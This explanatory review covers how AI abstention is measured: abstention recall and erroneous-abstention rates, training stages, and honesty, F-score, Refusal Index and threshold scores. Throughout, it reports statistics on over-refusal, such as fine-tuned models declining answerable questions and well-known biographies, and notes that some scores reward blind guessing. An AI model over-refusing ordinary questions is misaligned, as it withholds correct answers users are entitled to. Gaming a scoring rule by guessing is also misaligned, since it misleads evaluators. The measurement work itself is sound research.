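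The refusal tests used UnknownBench, balanced so that half of the questions are answerable. Its three parts contain questions with false premises (FalseQA), questions about invented concepts (NEC), and search questions with some nouns replaced by invented ones (RefuNQ). Among the fine-tuned models, Recall Rewrite had the highest abstention recall and the lowest precision on all three parts. Because the classes are balanced, the erroneous-abstention rate is E = A × (1 − precision)/precision, where A is abstention recall, so Recall Rewrite also had the highest erroneous-abstention rate of these models.

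| Test | Precision, ordinary examples | A | E | Precision, Recall Rewrite | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 83.1% | 57% | 12% | 74.0% | 64% | 23% |
| NEC | 79.0% | 44% | 12% | 71.4% | 66% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 67.7% | 51% | 24% | 62.6% | 79% | 47% |

Both rates rose on every test, so neither model is better on both. If the ordinary model refused extra questions at random until its E matched Recall Rewrite's, its A would be 62%, 53% and 66% on the three tests. Recall Rewrite's A is 13 points higher than this on NEC and RefuNQ, so its extra refusals there were selective. On FalseQA it is only 2 points higher, so the extra refusals were barely better than random.

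Random refusal is an easy baseline to beat, and Becker and colleagues didn't publish results for a confidence threshold on the ordinary model. Their data therefore can't show whether Recall Rewrite improved the tradeoff between abstention recall and erroneous-abstention rate, or only moved the model further along a tradeoff the ordinary model could already achieve with a threshold.

The E of 47% on RefuNQ may also be too high, because the benchmark's labels count declining a real question as an error even when the model couldn't have answered it. When the researchers asked for biographies of 500 people, Recall Rewrite refused 252 and the ordinary model refused 4. They found that nearly all the extra refusals concerned people and topics the ordinary model had made false claims about, though Recall Rewrite also refused some well-known ones.

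A further experiment suggests that training a model to state facts it doesn't know makes it abstain less. Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and varied the share of factual claims that the base model already knew. The trained model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when all the claims were known, 13 when half were known, and 4 when none were.

### Abstention at each stage of post-training

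Companies usually train a chat model in several stages, any of which could change how often it abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a model family whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Training starts from the Llama 3.1 base model and has three stages: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of replies in which one is preferred, and reinforcement learning on tasks with answers or instructions that a program can check.

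Abstention recall rose during the first two stages on most kinds of question in Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark. The main exception was problems with missing context, where it dropped sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the example answers may have included few such problems. The reinforcement-learning stage then lowered recall, which they think may be because it rewarded only clear-cut correct answers.

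The paper reports precision for these checkpoints only in an appendix, and recall alone can't show whether they became better at recognising unanswerable questions or just more or less willing to answer. Some of the early rise may also come from training on similar questions, since Tülu's data includes the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always reduce abstention either. Becker and colleagues ran their biography test on three checkpoints of OLMo 3, another open model trained in similar stages. It refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies after the first stage, 200 after the second and 229 after reinforcement learning. In the biographies it wrote, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. These figures don't give A or E either, because nobody checked what the model would have written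 about the people it declined to describe.

Both model families are open, so a tester could see how each training stage changed the two rates by computing them for every checkpoint on the same closed-book questions, using the first-stage checkpoint's forced answers as the reference.

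## Can one number replace the pair?

Leaderboards and release decisions require a single ranking of models, which two rates often don't provide. In the earlier trade-off example, the medium setting prevents fewer errors than the heavy setting but withholds fewer correct answers, so neither is better on both rates. Researchers have therefore combined the underlying counts into single scores. Most of these scores contain an implicit assumption about how much harm an error does. One of them, the Refusal Index, is designed not to depend on how often the model abstains.

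### The honesty score

Yang and colleagues, who defined prudence and over-conservativeness, average prudence with one minus over-conservativeness and call the result an honesty score. With abstention recall (A) as prudence and the erroneous-abstention rate (E) as over-conservativeness:

Honesty = (A + 1 − E) / 2

A model that abstains at random gets an honesty score of 50% on average, whether it abstains always, sometimes or never. This makes the score much harder to game than either rate alone. The score depends only on the gap between the two rates, so it ranks models in the same order as A − E.

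Giving the two rates equal weight amounts to choosing a penalty for errors. When each error deducts λ points, the mean score is p(1 − E) − λ(1 − p)(1 − A), where p is the reference accuracy. If λ equals p/(1 − p), this simplifies to p(A − E), and the mean score and the honesty score rank models identically. At other penalties they can disagree. In the example, p is 0.6, so the matching penalty is 1.5. The medium setting (E = 10%, A = 60%) and the heavy setting (E = 30%, A = 80%) both have an honesty score of 75%, but the medium setting scores more points at λ = 1 (380 against 340 on 1,000 questions) and the heavy setting scores more at λ = 3 (180 against 60).

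The matching penalty also changes with the test. For Mistral-7B, it is about 2.5 on the easiest part of LAMA and 0.55 on PopQA. A developer who used honesty scores on both sets would in effect penalize an error more than four times as heavily on the easier one, probably without meaning to.

HTX, a Singapore government agency, and the AI company Mistral used the score in their *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026). Their test mixes answerable questions with eight kinds of unanswerable query, such as requests for live prices or private information, and uses the benchmark's own labels instead of a reference model. The model's honesty score was 86.9% and its prudence 73.6%, so it answered more than a quarter of the queries it should have declined. HTX and Mistral intend the model for settings where inventing an answer is strictly worse than refusing, so an equally weighted average is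 a poor measure of it.

Those two figures also imply an over-conservativeness of −0.2%, which is impossible, and rounding doesn't explain it. The model probably refused almost no answerable questions. One of the figures was probably calculated slightly differently, which the counts would confirm or rule out.

### The F-score

SimpleQA's designers proposed a different combination, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and selective accuracy. If c is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and r is the share on which it abstains, this works out as:

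F = 2c / (2 − r)

The appendix to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* includes a warning that this score, F, always favours guessing when the guess has at least a 50% chance of being right. F can also favour less likely guesses. When F is written in terms of question counts, replacing one abstention with an answer that has probability q of being right adds an average of 2q to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F whenever q is greater than F/2, which is below 50% unless F is already 1.

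Weak models therefore gain from guesses that are very unlikely to be right. In SimpleQA results from Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B had an F-score of 7%, so a guess with a 4% chance of being right would have raised it. This is equivalent to giving one point for a correct answer and deducting F/(2 − F) points for an error. The deduction can never exceed one point, so the F-score is a poor choice when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

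Pan and colleagues object to the F-score for another reason. They ran models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees, and the F-score varied widely. For Qwen3-32B, it was lower with the most cautious prompt than with the least cautious one, by 71% of the model's average F-score. The prompts mainly changed how readily the model declined to answer. They taught it nothing and, as far as the researchers could tell, did not make its answers less accurate.

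This change in the F-score is a defect if the score is meant to measure how well a model recognises its own errors, because such a measure should stay roughly the same for both versions. A measure of usefulness should change, because users of the cautious version get fewer correct answers.

### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to measure only how well a model recognizes questions it would get wrong. The index is the Spearman rank correlation, across questions, between the model's probability of refusing and its probability of answering wrongly. It is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

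Measuring those probabilities directly would take many replies per question. The researchers estimate the correlation from the two-pass procedure described earlier, in which the model answers again, without the option to refuse, every question it declined:

1. Sort the questions into four groups, by whether the model refused and whether its answer, free or forced, was wrong.
2. Assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly it prompts a refusal and one for how strongly it prompts an error, and that the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.
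3. Place a cut-off on each score so that the shares of questions above the cut-offs equal the observed refusal rate and error rate.
4. Find the ρ that best reproduces the four counts.
5. Convert it to a rank correlation: Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

Statisticians call the second step a Gaussian copula. It describes how the refusal and error probabilities vary together without restricting how either one is distributed.

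At the medium setting, the model abstains on 300 of 1,000 questions. If its forced answers match the reference model's, its answer is or would be wrong on 400 questions, including 240 of those on which it abstains. If abstentions and errors were unrelated, that overlap would be 120. The overlap of 240 gives a ρ of 0.77 and a Refusal Index of 0.75. The table gives all three scores for the four settings in the trade-off example.

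| Setting | E | A | Honesty | F-score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2% | 30% | 64% | 63% | 0.74 |
| Medium | 10% | 60% | 75% | 64% | 0.75 |
| Heavy | 30% | 80% | 75% | 56% | 0.69 |
| Other loss | 20% | 64% | 72% | 59% | 0.63 |

The other-loss setting was not the best choice at any penalty, but only the Refusal Index ranks it last. The honesty score ranks it above the light setting, and the F-score ranks it above the heavy setting.

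### How good is the evidence for it?

Pan and colleagues tested the Refusal Index on 16 models and five datasets. They measured stability with the coefficient of variation, which is each score's standard deviation across the four prompts divided by its mean. Averaged over the five models they list, it was 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.22 for the F-score and 0.19 for selective accuracy. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, with a coefficient of 0.23 for the Refusal Index. Its published index on SimpleQA is also suspect, because the estimate of 0.25 lies outside its own 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

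They also compared the index with their slower check, which samples 100 replies per question and uses the share of refusals to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. They scored these predictions with AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong has a higher refusal rate than one it gets right. Across models, the Refusal Index had an 85% correlation with this AUROC, the highest of the scores they compared.

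Pan and colleagues report that the Gaussian copula fitted their counts better, on average, than three alternatives, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the refusal rate and error rate are fixed, only one of the four counts can vary, and a formula with one adjustable parameter can usually match a single number exactly. Counts from one run therefore give almost no information about which copula is right. The index's stability across prompts is better evidence, because a badly wrong assumption should make the index drift as the refusal rate changes.

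The Refusal Index does worst at ranking models consistently. Pan and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how consistently each score ranked the models across eight evaluation settings. W is 1 for identical rankings and was 0.25 for random ones in their setup. The F-score reached 0.90 and the Refusal Index only 0.47.

Their explanation is that the F-score mostly tracks accuracy, which alone reaches an agreement of 0.87. When they statistically removed the effect of accuracy, the F-score's agreement fell to 0.10, while the index's stayed at 0.50. That is a fair point, but the other adjustments are less favourable to the index. Removing the effect of the refusal rate instead put the F-score ahead, 0.48 to 0.35. With both effects removed, the index led by only 0.49 to 0.39.

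Some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences between tasks. The index averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts and 0.24 when the prompt contained documents that contradicted each other. Mistral-Large ranked first of five models on the contradictory documents and last on documents that supported false statements, so a model's index on one test poorly predicts its index on another. Pan and colleagues estimate that the index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to reach a coefficient of variation of 0.1.

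### Same ranking, different usefulness

Even a perfectly measured Refusal Index would not be enough to choose a model, because it does not measure how readily the model abstains. The table shows three versions of one invented model on 1,000 questions, 600 of which it would get right if forced to answer. All three have the same hidden scores and a Refusal Index of 0.75, and differ only in the cut-off for abstaining.

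| Abstentions | E | A | Right | Wrong | Score, λ = 0.25 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 24% | 594 | 306 | **518** | 288 | −324 |
| 300 | 10% | 60% | 540 | 160 | 500 | **380** | 60 |
| 600 | 40% | 91% | 362 | 38 | 353 | 324 | **248** |

At λ = 3, the version that abstains 100 times does much worse than always abstaining, while the one that abstains 600 times does well. At λ = 0.25, the version that abstains 100 times does better than the one that abstains 600 times.

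In Pan and colleagues' results, GLM-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are a real pair of this kind, both with an index of 0.30 on SimpleQA. GLM-4.5 refused 79% of the questions, got 6% right and got 15% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 42%, got 19% right and got 39% wrong. Gemini therefore gave about three times as many correct answers as GLM-4.5 and more than twice as many wrong ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in the models' knowledge, which is why the invented example holds knowledge constant.

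The distinction matters to a developer because a new prompt or threshold can correct a model that abstains too rarely, but won't help much if the model abstains on the wrong questions.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the two properties separately in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. To measure how well its confidence ranks questions, they first made it choose an answer to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It got 63.7% right, and the probability it gave its chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. To measure its willingness to abstain, they then let it abstain and found that it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77%.

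However, a good confidence signal doesn't guarantee good abstentions. With the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, E was about 53% and A about 63%, not much better than abstaining at random. At the same abstention rate, a strict threshold on a signal with an AUROC of 0.90 could have reached an E of roughly 36% and an A of roughly 93%, assuming confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers.

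The prompt may explain part of the shortfall, because it said that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. The model's preferred option also changed on 18% of the questions, so the two rates are rough. Still, an AUROC computed from confidence can make a model's abstentions look much better than they are. The Refusal Index avoids this problem because it uses the refusals themselves.

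### Scores with a stated threshold

A developer who knows how much an error matters relative to a correct answer can set the penalty accordingly and use the mean score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty too, by writing the scoring rule into each question. Their rule uses a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. This ranks models exactly as scoring abstentions 0 and penalizing errors by λ = t/(1 − t) does. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

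A test must state its penalty for wrong answers in advance because the harm they cause varies so much. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the expansion of an acronym with inventing an elevator's capacity limit. A model that doesn't know the penalty can't choose the right level of caution, and a grader who picks the penalty afterwards favors whichever model happens to suit it. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that without a stated threshold, no model is best in general unless it is always correct.

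Their experiment on SimpleQA shows how much a declaration can matter. The table gives the mean score per question when each error subtracts one point.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

All four models improved, and the order of the lower three reversed. The gaps in the middle column are small, and Kalai and colleagues didn't intend a controlled comparison of the models, so the reversal is stronger evidence about the effect of the scoring than about which model is better.

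The rule also affects which methods look worth adopting. The researchers tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would count against it on most leaderboards. With a stated penalty of one point, the check raised the mean score from 0.18 to 0.30.

A threshold score still mixes several abilities. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 small model versions that Moon tested scored below a model that always abstains. The OLMo 3 versions abstained on 48% to 70% of questions and the Tulu 3 versions on 5% to 6%, so very different behaviour led to similar failures. A negative score could mean that a model lacks knowledge, ranks its answers badly or doesn't adjust its abstention to the threshold. The last is plausible because one line about the reply format changed how often Moon's models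 abstained far more than the threshold did.

The choice of scale can also exaggerate or hide a difference. At a threshold of 0.9, Moon compared two ways of deciding when to abstain. For the same replies, the gap between them was 0.006 points when abstentions earned 0.9, and 0.063 when abstentions earned zero and errors lost nine points.

Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, so a developer of a general assistant should run tests with and without one.

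### Which number for which purpose?

| Purpose | Suitable number |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model when the developer knows the cost of an error | Mean score at that penalty, on questions like the users' own |
| Comparing how well models pick out their own errors when they abstain at different rates | Refusal Index, with its interval |
| Testing whether a model adapts to the stakes | Scores at several stated thresholds, with the abstention rate at each |
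| Summarising one test when nobody can name a penalty | Honesty score, with A and E beside it |
| Comparing a model with older SimpleQA results | F-score |

Some prominent evaluations already publish more than one number. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses accuracy as its main measure and also reports the abstention rate, selective accuracy and the F-score. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, included separate scores for accuracy and for avoiding hallucinations, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). These figures describe what a model did, but readers can't work out from them how many correct answers it withheld.

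Reporting raw counts solves this problem. A reader can't recover A and E from an honesty score of 75%, which fits both the medium and the heavy setting. A reader who has the six counts defined earlier can calculate A, E, the honesty score, the F-score and the mean score at any penalty, including the effect of answers that changed during training. The Refusal Index needs one more count, the number of abstentions on which the tested model's own forced answer was right. Seven counts per model and test set are enough to compute every score in the table for a given prompt, and they fit in one row of an appendix.
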